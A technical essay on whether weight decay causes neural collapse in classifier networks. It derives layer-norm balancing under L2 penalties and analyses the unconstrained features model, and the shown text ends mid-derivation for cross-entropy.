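# Does Weight Decay Explain Neural Collapse? Regularisation and the Geometry of Trained Classifiers

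## What neural collapse is, and what it would mean for weight decay to explain it

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layer of many neural network classifiers when training continues long after the network gets every training example right. The network sends all examples of a class to nearly the same point. The points for the different classes sit at equal distances from one another, and the weights that turn a point into class scores line up with these points. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Researchers still disagree about its cause, but a leading candidate is weight decay, the routine practice of shrinking a network's weights slightly at every training step.

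A classifier of this kind has two parts. All the layers except the last turn an input, say a photograph, into a vector of d numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies that vector by a matrix W, the classifier, which has one row for each of the K classes. The result is K class scores, or logits, and the highest score decides the answer. If the feature vectors of all N training examples stand side by side as the columns of a matrix H, the logits for the whole training set are WH. (Most real networks also add a constant, the bias, to each score.)

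Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an example with logits z and true class y it equals

−log( exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ).

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits (2, 0, 0) and the first class is correct. The prediction is right, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.24. Doubling the logits to (4, 0, 0) leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.04. No finite logits bring cross-entropy to zero, so training can always lower it further by making the logits larger. Squared loss, in contrast, is the squared distance between the logits and a target vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so it reaches zero when the two match.

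Under either loss, a network can stop making training errors while its loss is still well above the minimum. Papyan and colleagues call the period after that point the terminal phase of training, and the collapse becomes pronounced during this phase.

### The four properties and their metrics

Suppose each class has n training examples, so N = Kn. Write μ_k for the average feature vector of class k and μ_G for the average over all examples. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the centred class means, μ_k − μ_G. Neural collapse means that four properties occur together.

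Under NC1, features shrink to their class means. The standard metric is Tr(Σ_within Σ_between†)/K, where Σ_within is the covariance of features around their own class mean, Σ_between is the covariance of the class means around μ_G, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. This noise-to-signal ratio goes to zero under collapse. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) uses the simpler ratio Tr(Σ_within)/Tr(Σ_between), so NC1 values from different papers are not always comparable.

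NC2 says that the centred class means form a simplex frame (in full, a simplex equiangular tight frame): K vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(K−1). With K = 3 the frame fits in a plane, for example as

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each pair has cosine −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, and the three vectors sum to zero. This is the widest angle that all pairs of three vectors can share. If every pair of K unit vectors has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c, which cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1). With ten classes the minimum is −1/9 (about 96 degrees), and with a thousand it is −1/999, so the vectors are nearly at right angles. The usual metric averages |cosine + 1/(K−1)| over all pairs of centred class means. A second metric checks whether the means have equal lengths by dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their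 average.

Centring matters because many networks end their feature layers with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine, so the raw class means of these networks cannot form a simplex frame. But if the raw means are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting their average leaves exactly a simplex frame. This is why Jacot and colleagues can count orthogonal class means as NC2.

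NC3 says that the rows of the classifier align with the class means. The metric rescales Wᵀ and M to unit size and takes the distance between them:

‖ Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. NC4 says that the network decides by nearest class mean, and its metric is the share of test examples on which the network's answer differs from that rule.

In practice, none of these metrics reaches exactly zero. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, point out that there is no agreed cut-off and that the metrics have different scales. Their smallest NC2 and NC3 values were around 0.1, while NC1 could fall ten times lower. They dropped NC4 from their main analysis because it held whenever training accuracy came close to 100%, whatever the other three metrics did, which makes a good NC4 score weak evidence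 of collapse.

A network can also show some of these properties without the others. Zhao and colleagues report a run with NC1 at 0.01 and NC2 at 0.14, as good as any in their comparison, but NC3 remained at 0.49. A claim that something "causes neural collapse" therefore needs to specify which properties it covers.

### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet), using three families of architecture (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). Each dataset had equal numbers of examples per class, and they used no data augmentation. They minimised cross-entropy using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. For each of the 21 pairings of dataset and architecture, they tried many learning rates and kept the network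 with the lowest final test error. During training, the class means moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, the classifier became more closely aligned with the means, and within-class variation kept falling well after the training error was effectively zero.

Every run used weight decay, set to 0.0001 for ImageNet and 0.0005 for the other datasets. The paper's stated training objective contains no penalty term, and the experiments swept the learning rate but not the weight decay. This was ordinary practice and not a flaw in a paper that aimed to document a pattern, but the original evidence cannot separate an effect of cross-entropy and gradient descent from an effect of weight decay.

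The paper's theory has a related gap. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4, provided the classifier is the optimal one for the collapsed features. But collapsed features span only K−1 directions, so many classifiers fit them equally well. Both versions of the proof use the classifier of smallest norm, one through a pseudo-inverse and the other through a max-margin problem that minimises ‖W‖² directly. A separate theorem shows that a simplex frame is the best way to place K class means against faint random noise, but only when no mean is longer than 1. Without that cap, moving the means further out would keep reducing errors. The mathematics therefore already limits size, and the question is what imposes those limits in a real training run.

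The paper also linked collapse to better generalisation. Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase by a median of about 0.35 percentage points, although it fell for some networks (DenseNet on ImageNet went from 65.04% to 62.38%). *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) confirmed the collapse on training data but found that it does not hold on test data. Below, "neural collapse" refers to collapse on the training set.

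### Weight decay, coupled and decoupled

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) traces weight decay to a 1988 rule by Hanson and Pratt that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 before each gradient step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss, where θ is all the weights and λ is the strength of the decay. The penalty's gradient is λθ, so a step with learning rate η subtracts ηλθ from the weights, which multiplies them by 1 − ηλ.

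The equivalence breaks down once the optimiser transforms the gradient before using it. Adam, for instance, divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. Write A(·) for whatever transformation the optimiser applies. The two update rules are then:

- coupled (Adam with an L2 penalty): θ ← θ − η A(∇f + λθ)
- decoupled (AdamW): θ ← θ − η A(∇f) − ηλθ

Under coupled decay, the optimiser rescales the shrinkage along with the gradient, so weights with large past gradients shrink relatively less. Zhao and colleagues find that this difference from decoupled decay can by itself determine whether a network collapses. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that even momentum is enough to break the exact match between coupled and decoupled decay. Much of the theory uses the term "weight decay" for an L2 penalty, so its conclusions need further argument before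 they apply to AdamW.

Under both rules, the decay acts on the weights, so it can shrink the features only through the layers that produce them.

### Three meanings of "balanced norms"

Explanations based on weight decay usually say that it balances norms. The literature uses that idea for three different facts.

Under neural collapse, all centred class means have the same length, and so do all rows of W. This equality is part of NC2 and NC3, and Papyan and colleagues measured it directly.

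An L2 penalty also determines the size ratio between the classifier and the features. NC3 doesn't measure this ratio because its metric divides out the sizes, so a classifier a hundred times larger than its features can satisfy NC3 perfectly. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a simplified model that treats the features as free variables, with penalty strength λ_W on the classifier and λ_H on the features. At the minimum, every feature vector of class k equals √(λ_W/(λ_H n)) times row k of W, where n is the number of examples per class. With equal penalty strengths and 5,000 examples per class, each feature vector is about 1/71 as long as its classifier row. Summed over all examples, the feature penalty equals the classifier penalty, λ_H‖H‖² = λ_W‖W‖².

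The last is balancedness, a relation between adjacent linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂:

W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ.

Balance forces the two matrices to have the same non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions) and forces those directions to match where the layers meet. Having equal norms is a much weaker condition. If W₁ stretches the first axis by 1 and the second by 2, while W₂ stretches the first by 2 and the second by 1, the matrices have equal norms and equal singular values. But W₁W₁ᵀ has diagonal (1, 4) and W₂ᵀW₂ has diagonal (4, 1), so the layers are not balanced.

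Of these meanings, balancedness also has the clearest alternative explanation to weight decay. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant without any penalty. Layers that start small, and hence nearly balanced, stay nearly balanced. The presence of balanced layers in a trained network therefore doesn't show that weight decay balanced them.

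### Four claims that "weight decay explains collapse" could make

The strongest reading is that weight decay is sufficient, meaning that a network trained with penalised weights to a low enough loss will collapse. Several theorems have this form, each under its own conditions. In the simplified model of Zhu and colleagues, every global minimiser is collapsed if the classes are equal in size and there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, require only a near-optimal loss instead of an exact minimum, but add batch normalisation (a rescaling of each feature across a batch of examples) before the last layer. Jacot and colleagues cover networks trained end to end, provided that the first layer is very wide and the last layers are linear. These results depend heavily on their conditions. If a network outside those conditions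 had a minimum of the penalised loss that was not collapsed, that would show that weight decay alone is not sufficient.

A different claim is that weight decay is necessary for neural collapse. Zhao and colleagues argue for this from about 3,900 training runs, but only for training of realistic length, and they say that collapse might still occur without weight decay in the limit of unlimited training. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, disagree and attribute collapse to gradient descent and cross-entropy "rather than explicit regularization". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem of Ji and colleagues concerns the direction in which features and classifier grow over unlimited time, and a run of 200 epochs may not come near that limit. Their experiments on real networks without weight decay are harder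 to reconcile with the claim that it is necessary.

Weight decay might instead select among solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose a collapsed network fits its targets exactly under squared loss and has more feature dimensions than classes. Adding to each feature vector its own arbitrary vector that W maps to zero leaves the logits and the loss unchanged but destroys NC1. Kothapalli's (2022) review of the theory, *Neural Collapse*, makes the general point that the minimisers are not unique without norm constraints. A penalty on feature size removes the arbitrary additions, because they lengthen the features without improving the fit. Fit does not fully determine geometry in real training either. Zhao and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in momentum and found almost the same final training loss but clearly different collapse metrics. Because both runs used the same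 weight decay, this result also shows that the optimiser affects which solution is selected. In addition, a penalty that selects small solutions need not always select collapsed ones.

The most modest claim is that weight decay only speeds up a collapse that would happen anyway. Rupa (2026) offers some support for this in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*. In small networks trained first on cross-entropy and then on squared loss, the average feature length at the moment of collapse hardly depended on the decay, but the decay did change how soon the networks collapsed. In a fully connected network trained on the MNIST digits, the average length over three seeds was 1.04 with decay at 0.00001 and 0.98 with decay five times stronger. But Rupa also reports that too little or too much decay prevents collapse within the training budget. The claim about speed doesn't readily explain why strong decay would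 prevent collapse, since more decay should only bring it sooner. When decay is too weak, we can't tell from a finite run whether the network will never collapse or just hasn't collapsed yet.

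## How an L2 penalty balances the norms of adjacent layers

If a classifier becomes ten times larger and its features ten times smaller, every logit stays the same. The training loss therefore cannot settle how the two should share the size of the logits, but an L2 penalty can. In the simplest case, the classifier is one number w, the feature is one number h, and the logit wh has a fixed value c. The penalty is

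(λ_W/2)w² + (λ_H/2)h².

The product of these two terms is fixed at λ_Wλ_H c²/4, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The total penalty is therefore smallest when λ_W w² = λ_H h². With c = 6 and equal penalty strengths λ, the total penalty is 6λ for w = h = √6 and 18.5λ for w = 6 and h = 1. If the penalty on w is four times as strong as the penalty on h, the total is smallest when h = 2w.

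Ginsburg (2020), in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, studied how training reaches this split when the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The solutions with zero loss form a hyperbola. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) ends at a point on the hyperbola that depends on where training started. Weight decay adds a second phase, in which the weights move along the hyperbola towards one of the balanced points, (1, 1) or (−1, −1). They stop slightly short of a perfect fit, because a slightly worse fit allows smaller weights.

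### From numbers to matrices

Matrices have more freedom than a single scaling factor. For any invertible d × d matrix A,

(WA⁻¹)(AH) = WH,

so replacing W by WA⁻¹ and H by AH changes neither the logits nor the loss. This is the rescaling symmetry. Now suppose that W and H, with the features as free variables, form a stationary point of the penalised loss, meaning that no small movement changes it to first order. Choose the movement A = I + εS, where S is any symmetric matrix and ε is tiny. To first order, ‖W‖² changes by −2ε Tr(S WᵀW) and ‖H‖² changes by +2ε Tr(S HHᵀ). The loss itself does not change, so the changes in the penalty must cancel:

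Tr( S(λ_H HHᵀ − λ_W WᵀW) ) = 0 for every symmetric S.

Only the zero matrix passes this test for every S, which gives the stationarity condition

λ_W WᵀW = λ_H HHᵀ.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves the balance condition for equal penalties directly from the gradient equations. The condition holds for any differentiable loss.

Both sides are d × d matrices, with one row and column per feature coordinate. On the diagonal, the condition matches the squared length of each column of W to the sum of squares of the corresponding feature coordinate over all training examples. Taking the trace recovers the equality of total penalties, λ_W‖W‖² = λ_H‖H‖². The full condition also forces the features to span exactly the directions the classifier uses. But it holds at saddle points as well as minima, and even when W and H are both zero, so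 satisfying it doesn't show that a solution is good.

Ordinary weight decay penalises only the weights, so the features are no longer penalised directly. Suppose the layer before the classifier is linear, so that H = W₁X, where X is the input matrix. With equal decay on both layers, the same argument gives WᵀW = W₁W₁ᵀ, so the two weight matrices are balanced. The features satisfy HHᵀ = W₁XXᵀW₁ᵀ, which is proportional to WᵀW only under further conditions, for instance if XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The relation between classifier and features derived for the free-feature model therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to a real network. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) starts from the same first-order conditions and derives a self-consistency formula that networks trained with weight decay must satisfy once they converge.

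### What happens to the imbalance during training

Training may end before it gets near a stationary point, so the speed of balancing matters too. Let W₁ and W₂ be adjacent linear layers, let the loss depend on them only through their product P = W₂W₁, and write G for −∂L/∂P. Under gradient flow with decay strength λ on both layers,

dW₂/dt = GW₁ᵀ − λW₂

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀG − λW₁.

The product rule then gives

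d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂ − 2λW₂ᵀW₂

d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂ − 2λW₁W₁ᵀ.

The terms containing G are the same in both lines. Subtracting removes them, so the imbalance D = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ obeys

dD/dt = −2λD, and hence D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0).

Setting λ = 0 gives the conservation law of Du and colleagues. With weight decay, every entry of D shrinks at the same rate, regardless of the data and the loss. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) state the result for any two adjacent layers, provided the loss is a differentiable function of their product.

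The value that the imbalance converges to depends on the penalty. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a further regulariser of strength γ to the first of two linear layers. The imbalance then converges to −(γ/λ)I instead of zero, at the same exponential rate.

Decay balances the layers only in combination with the loss gradient. If the loss gradient were zero, decay would multiply both layers by the same factor. D would shrink, but a layer three times as large as its neighbour would remain three times as large. The loss gradient changes this ratio by pushing the product back up without changing D. Take two weights of 3 and 1, so that D = 9 − 1 = 8, and suppose the loss holds their product at 3. By the time decay has halved D, the weights are about 2.37 and 1.27, and their ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.9. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*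 (2026) derives an equation for this kind of ratio in two-layer ReLU networks, comparing a neuron's outgoing weight with the norm of its incoming weights. The decay strength cancels out of the equation, so only the loss gradient changes the ratio.

A ReLU between the layers weakens the law. Scaling a neuron's input by a positive number scales its output by the same factor, but ReLU does not commute with general matrices, so the only symmetry left is a separate positive scaling for each neuron. Du and colleagues show that, without decay, gradient flow conserves each neuron's squared incoming weight norm minus its squared outgoing weight norm. For convolutional layers, they prove conservation only for the difference between the layers' total squared norms. Equal decay makes these differences shrink as e^(−2λt) too. But the per-neuron differences are only the diagonal of D, and *A Commutator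 Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nonlinear training can create off-diagonal imbalance even when every neuron starts balanced.

This is a serious restriction for image classifiers, many of which have a ReLU just before their features. Normalised layers also need not end up with equal weight norms. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), weight decay drives all such layers towards the same ratio of gradient norm to weight norm.

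The full matrix law is more likely to hold inside the attention layers of transformers, where pairs of weight matrices multiply each other directly. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and found that the imbalance between such a pair vanished when they used weight decay, and vanished sooner when the decay was stronger. They used the AdamW optimiser, for which the exponential law is not guaranteed to hold. In LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they also found that the rows of the query and key matrices had nearly matching norms. That fits the theory, but the experiment that varied the decay is better evidence, because layers can also be balanced from the start.

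### How long balancing takes

A step of size η in plain gradient descent corresponds to an amount η of training time, so each step multiplies D by roughly 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that factor is 0.9999, and the half-life is

ln 2 / (2ηλ) ≈ 6,900 steps.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 steps per epoch at batch size 128, so the half-life is about 18 epochs. Cutting the step size tenfold lengthens it to about 69,000 steps, or 177 epochs.

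Since most schedules cut the step size during training, nearly all of this balancing happens early. For example, a 200-epoch run might use a step size of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. By the formula, about 2% of the initial imbalance remains after the first 100 epochs, and 1.6% remains at the end.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics* that momentum, at ordinary settings, mainly rescales time. In their continuous model, a coefficient of 0.9 makes training run ten times faster. If the decay passes through the momentum average, as in the usual coupled form, the half-life in the example drops to about 690 steps, less than two epochs. Decay at this strength could then balance the layers long before the terminal phase.

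### Finite steps and gradient noise

Real optimisers take steps of finite size, and this adds a term that gradient flow lacks. If a step changes weights w to w − ηg, their squared norm becomes

‖w‖² − 2η w·g + η²‖g‖².

The rescaling symmetry makes w·g equal for the two layers, so the middle terms cancel in the difference between their squared norms. The last terms generally do not cancel. Each step therefore adds η²(‖g₂‖² − ‖g₁‖²) to the difference, a second-order error that *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) also notes. Kunin and colleagues combine this effect with weight decay. In their formula, the difference in squared norms at time t is

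e^(−2λt) × (initial difference) + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) (‖g₂‖² − ‖g₁‖²) dτ.

They tested it on VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs at a step size of 0.1. The predicted norm differences between two adjacent convolutional layers matched the measured ones almost perfectly. The differences shrank exponentially when decay was strong enough, but followed more complicated paths under weaker decay because of the gradient term.

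In the two-number model, the gradient term helps balance the weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the smaller weight has the larger gradient and gains more from the η²g² term. Ginsburg proves that suitably sized steps reduce the imbalance even without decay, but warns that the effect fades as the loss approaches zero and may leave a large imbalance.

Stochastic gradient descent can keep the effect alive. It estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and these estimates can remain large when the average gradient is zero. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, model the process as a differential equation with random noise of strength T = η/S, where S is the batch size. For two numbers u and w that affect the loss only through their product,

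d|u² − w²|/dt = −TC₀ |u² − w²|,

where C₀ is the variance, across examples, of the derivative of the loss with respect to uw. The imbalance shrinks exponentially with no weight decay at all. Adding an L2 penalty of (λ/2)(u² + w²) raises the rate to TC₀ + 2λ. At η = 0.1, S = 128 and λ = 0.0005, noise and decay contribute equally when C₀ is about 1.3.

As a classifier fits its training examples more closely, their individual gradients approach zero and C₀ falls with them. Noise should therefore balance the layer norms mostly before the terminal phase, while the 2λ from weight decay stays constant.

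Noise can substitute for weight decay when each layer is a single number, but when the layers are matrices the two can lead training to different endpoints. The noise in stochastic gradient descent makes the size of the gradient fluctuations equal in the two layers, which need not equalise their norms. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a two-layer linear network in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Stochastic gradient descent equalised the layer norms only when the inputs varied equally in every direction, whereas gradient descent with weight decay always equalised them. In their equation for the equilibrium, stronger decay reduces the imbalance between the norms and stronger noise increases it.

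In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer linear network with skip connections to reproduce its input, with noise added to the labels. The effective layers (weights plus skip connection) must multiply to the identity, so if they were balanced, every singular value would be 1. When some coordinates had noisier labels than others, the first layer's singular values instead scaled with the fourth root of the noise variance. A coordinate with sixteen times the variance of another had a singular value twice as large, and the second layer's singular values were the inverses of the first's. Weight decay pulled the values towards 1, but the theory predicts that no finite amount makes them all equal to 1.

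Momentum can also produce imbalance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares pairs of trained networks and attributes more of the excess discrepancy in their output heads to imbalance created by momentum than to imbalance left over from initialisation. Weight decay removed the excess on one measure, but on another, based on the similarity index CKA, an excess remained at the larger of the two sizes tested.

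The noise accounts treat stochastic gradient descent as a continuous process or keep only the leading correction for step size, and they require the noise to persist. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge in *Parameter Symmetry* that the noise can vanish when a model fits its training data exactly, but they consider that case irrelevant to large language models, which have more text than they can fit. The case is much more relevant to classifiers in the terminal phase. Arditi and colleagues do not prove that training converges to their predicted solutions. Their experiments use toy models, fresh data at every step and a constant learning rate.

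### When noise and decay balance each other

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, make a more ambitious claim, that a balance between noise and decay aligns a layer's features, weights and gradients. They call it the canonical representation hypothesis. For the final classifier, part of it reads

WᵀW ∝ E[hhᵀ] ∝ E[ggᵀ],

where h is an example's feature vector, g is the negative gradient of its loss with respect to h, E is the average over training examples, and ∝ means "proportional to". Since E[hhᵀ] is HHᵀ/N, the first proportionality has the same form as the stationarity condition for penalised features, but here only the weights have a penalty. Three similar relations link the weights to the outputs of the layer and their gradients. With the relation between E[hhᵀ] and E[ggᵀ] counted separately on each side, there are six in total.

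The argument tracks how the second moments of a layer's outputs change in one training step. Learning changes them, weight decay shrinks them, and gradient noise expands them. Once the second moments stop changing on average, these contributions must sum to zero. If the weights are also at a local minimum, the learning term must align with the weights too, and all three matrices become proportional.

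The proof assumes that every example has roughly the same feature norm and the same gradient norm. The gradient assumption is hard for a classifier to meet, because a confidently classified example has a much smaller gradient than one near the decision boundary. The proof also requires both the average weights and their average second moments to be stationary. Together, these two requirements imply that the weight updates have no variance, which is generally not possible with small batches. Ziyin and colleagues identify this conflict as a main reason for the hypothesis to fail. In their experiments, different layers of one network often satisfied different subsets of the relations.

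If all six relations held, every non-zero singular value of W would be equal. The paper also argues that the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse in certain settings. This argument concerns noise and weight decay acting together at a special kind of stationary point, and it does not follow from the balancing effect of an L2 penalty.

### Why balance is not collapse

Any logit matrix Z has a balanced factorisation, provided that the feature dimension is at least the rank of Z. To construct one, write the singular value decomposition Z = USVᵀ, keeping only the non-zero singular values, and choose any matrix O with d rows and orthonormal columns. Then set

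W = (λ_H/λ_W)^(1/4) U√S Oᵀ and H = (λ_W/λ_H)^(1/4) O√S Vᵀ.

The product WH is Z, and both λ_W WᵀW and λ_H HHᵀ equal √(λ_Wλ_H) OSOᵀ. Balance therefore does not constrain the geometry of the logits.

For a concrete case, take three classes with two examples each and equal penalty strengths:

| Class | Classifier row | Features of the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) |
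| 2 | (0, 10, 0) | (0, 6, 0) and (0, 8, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 4) |

Because 3² + 4² = 5² and 6² + 8² = 10², both WᵀW and HHᵀ are diagonal with entries 25, 100 and 25. The layers are therefore balanced, and the network classifies all six examples correctly. But examples of the same class have different features, which violates NC1, and the centred class means have different lengths, which violates NC2. Some proofs for full networks use balance to help show that the features collapse when the logits do, but something other than balance has to make the logits collapse.

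That reason has to come from the trade-off between the loss and the size of the logits. For balanced factors, the total penalty is

(λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² = √(λ_Wλ_H) × (sum of the singular values of Z).

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues consider a loss with L2 penalties of equal strength on the two factors. They prove that any local minimum of this penalised loss is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on the factors' product, among products of the rank that the factors allow. Balancing thus turns two penalties on the factors into a single penalty on the logits, and whether the minimisers collapse depends on which logits minimise the sum of the loss and that penalty.

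## Why penalised solutions collapse when features are free variables

A large network can fit almost any labels, so its lower layers must be able to place the training examples almost anywhere in feature space. The unconstrained features model takes this flexibility to its limit. It leaves the lower layers out and lets the optimiser set every feature vector directly, alongside the classifier. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, studied the model with squared loss and no penalty. With L2 penalties on both parts, the quantity to minimise is

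f(W, H) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(Wh_i, y_i) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²,

where h_i is the feature vector of example i, y_i is its label and ℓ is the loss. The inputs do not appear in this formula, so two photographs of the same class are interchangeable. The proofs below depend on that.

Zhu and colleagues tested the assumption that features can be treated as free variables by training networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Wider networks fitted the labels better and collapsed more strongly, even though the images in a class no longer had anything in common. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty because all of the networks were trained with weight decay.

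### Turning two penalties into one

For balanced factors, the total penalty equals √(λ_Wλ_H) times the nuclear norm of the logits. It remains to show that no other way of splitting the same logits into W and H is cheaper. Let Z = WH, with singular value decomposition Z = USVᵀ, and write ‖Z‖_* for the nuclear norm. Then

‖Z‖_* = Tr(UᵀZV) = Tr( (UᵀW)(HV) ) ≤ ‖UᵀW‖ ‖HV‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖H‖.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because U and V have orthonormal columns, and multiplying by such a matrix in this way cannot increase the norm. Finally, ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2 for any two numbers. Taking a = √λ_W ‖W‖ and b = √λ_H ‖H‖ gives

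√(λ_Wλ_H) ‖Z‖_* ≤ (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖².

The balanced factorisation turns this into an equality, so it is the cheapest one.

If there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes, every K × N matrix can be written as a product WH. Minimising f over W and H then has the same solution as minimising

F(Z) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(z_i, y_i) + √(λ_Wλ_H) ‖Z‖_*

over the logits, where z_i is the logit vector of example i.

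This greatly simplifies the problem, because F is convex and f is not. A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never more than the average of its values there. f fails this test because flipping every sign in a good solution (W, H) gives (−W, −H), which has the same logits and the same penalty. The average of the two is a network of zeros, which predicts no better than chance and so has a higher value of f than either solution.

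### Why all examples of a class get the same logits

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, use convexity to show that if Z minimises F and the loss is strictly convex, the columns of Z within each class are identical. Reordering the columns of one class leaves the average loss unchanged, because the examples share a label. It doesn't change the singular values either, so the reordered matrix is also a minimiser. Averaging over all such reorderings replaces each column with its class average, and by convexity the resulting matrix is at least as good as Z. If the columns of a class differed, strict convexity would make the averaged matrix strictly better, so Z could not be a minimiser.

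If two examples of the first class in a two-class problem have logits (1, −1) and (3, −3), their average cross-entropy is 0.065. Giving both examples the average logits, (2, −2), lowers the loss to 0.018 and the nuclear norm of the two logit columns from 4.47 to 4. Spreading out the examples of a class therefore increases both the loss and the penalty.

Squared loss is strictly convex, but cross-entropy is not quite, because adding the same constant to all of an example's logits leaves the loss unchanged. Hong and Ling resolve this by showing that the nuclear norm forces each example's logits to sum to zero at the minimum.

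A similar argument applies to the classes. If they are equal in size, swapping the names of two classes doesn't change F. The minimiser is unique, so it must stay the same after every swap. The correct-class logit is therefore the same for every class, and all the wrong logits are equal. This leaves only two numbers, which depend on the loss. The first argument works for classes of any size, so in this model unequal class sizes can break the symmetry between classes, but the features within each class still collapse.

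### From logits back to features

It remains to carry the collapse over from the logits to the features, and here the balance condition λ_W WᵀW = λ_H HHᵀ does its work. Multiplying it by Hᵀ on the left and by H on the right gives λ_W ZᵀZ = λ_H (HᵀH)², and hence

HᵀH = √(λ_W/λ_H) (ZᵀZ)^(1/2).

The entries of HᵀH are the inner products between feature vectors, so they determine every length and every angle. The logits thus fix the features completely, apart from a rotation that turns features and classifier together. In particular, two examples with the same logits must have the same features, which is NC1. The matching formula for the classifier is

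WWᵀ = √(λ_H/λ_W) (ZZᵀ)^(1/2).

### The solution for squared loss

Let Y be the K × N matrix of one-hot labels, with a 1 for the correct class in each column and zeros elsewhere. With the customary factor of ½ and no bias, the problem is to minimise

(1/2N)‖Z − Y‖² + √(λ_Wλ_H) ‖Z‖_*.

Each row of Y contains n ones, and no two rows overlap, so Y has K singular values, all equal to √n. The best Z keeps the singular directions of Y and changes only the singular values. Each new value σ minimises

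(σ − √n)²/(2N) + √(λ_Wλ_H) σ,

which gives σ = √n − N√(λ_Wλ_H). The penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value, and because they were all equal to begin with, Y shrinks without changing shape. Dividing by √n gives

Z = (1 − Ks) Y, with s = √(nλ_Wλ_H).

Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, prove that when d is at least K, every minimiser has orthogonal class means of equal length, which therefore satisfy NC2 after centring. Each feature vector has squared length (1 − Ks)√(λ_W/(nλ_H)), and each classifier row points in the same direction as its class mean.

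Tirer and Bruna find that when the bias is unpenalised, the raw class means form a simplex frame and the bias supplies the constant 1/K that all the logits share. They have no closed-form solution for a bias with its own penalty, but in their experiments the centred features still formed a simplex frame.

### The solution for cross-entropy

By the symmetry argument, the only unknown under cross-entropy is the gap g between the correct logit and each wrong one. The loss of every example is log(1 + (K−1)e^(−g)). The logit matrix has K−1 non-zero singular values, each equal to √n g, so the penalty is s(K−1)g. The sum is smallest when its derivative is zero, which means

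1/(e^g + K − 1) = s.

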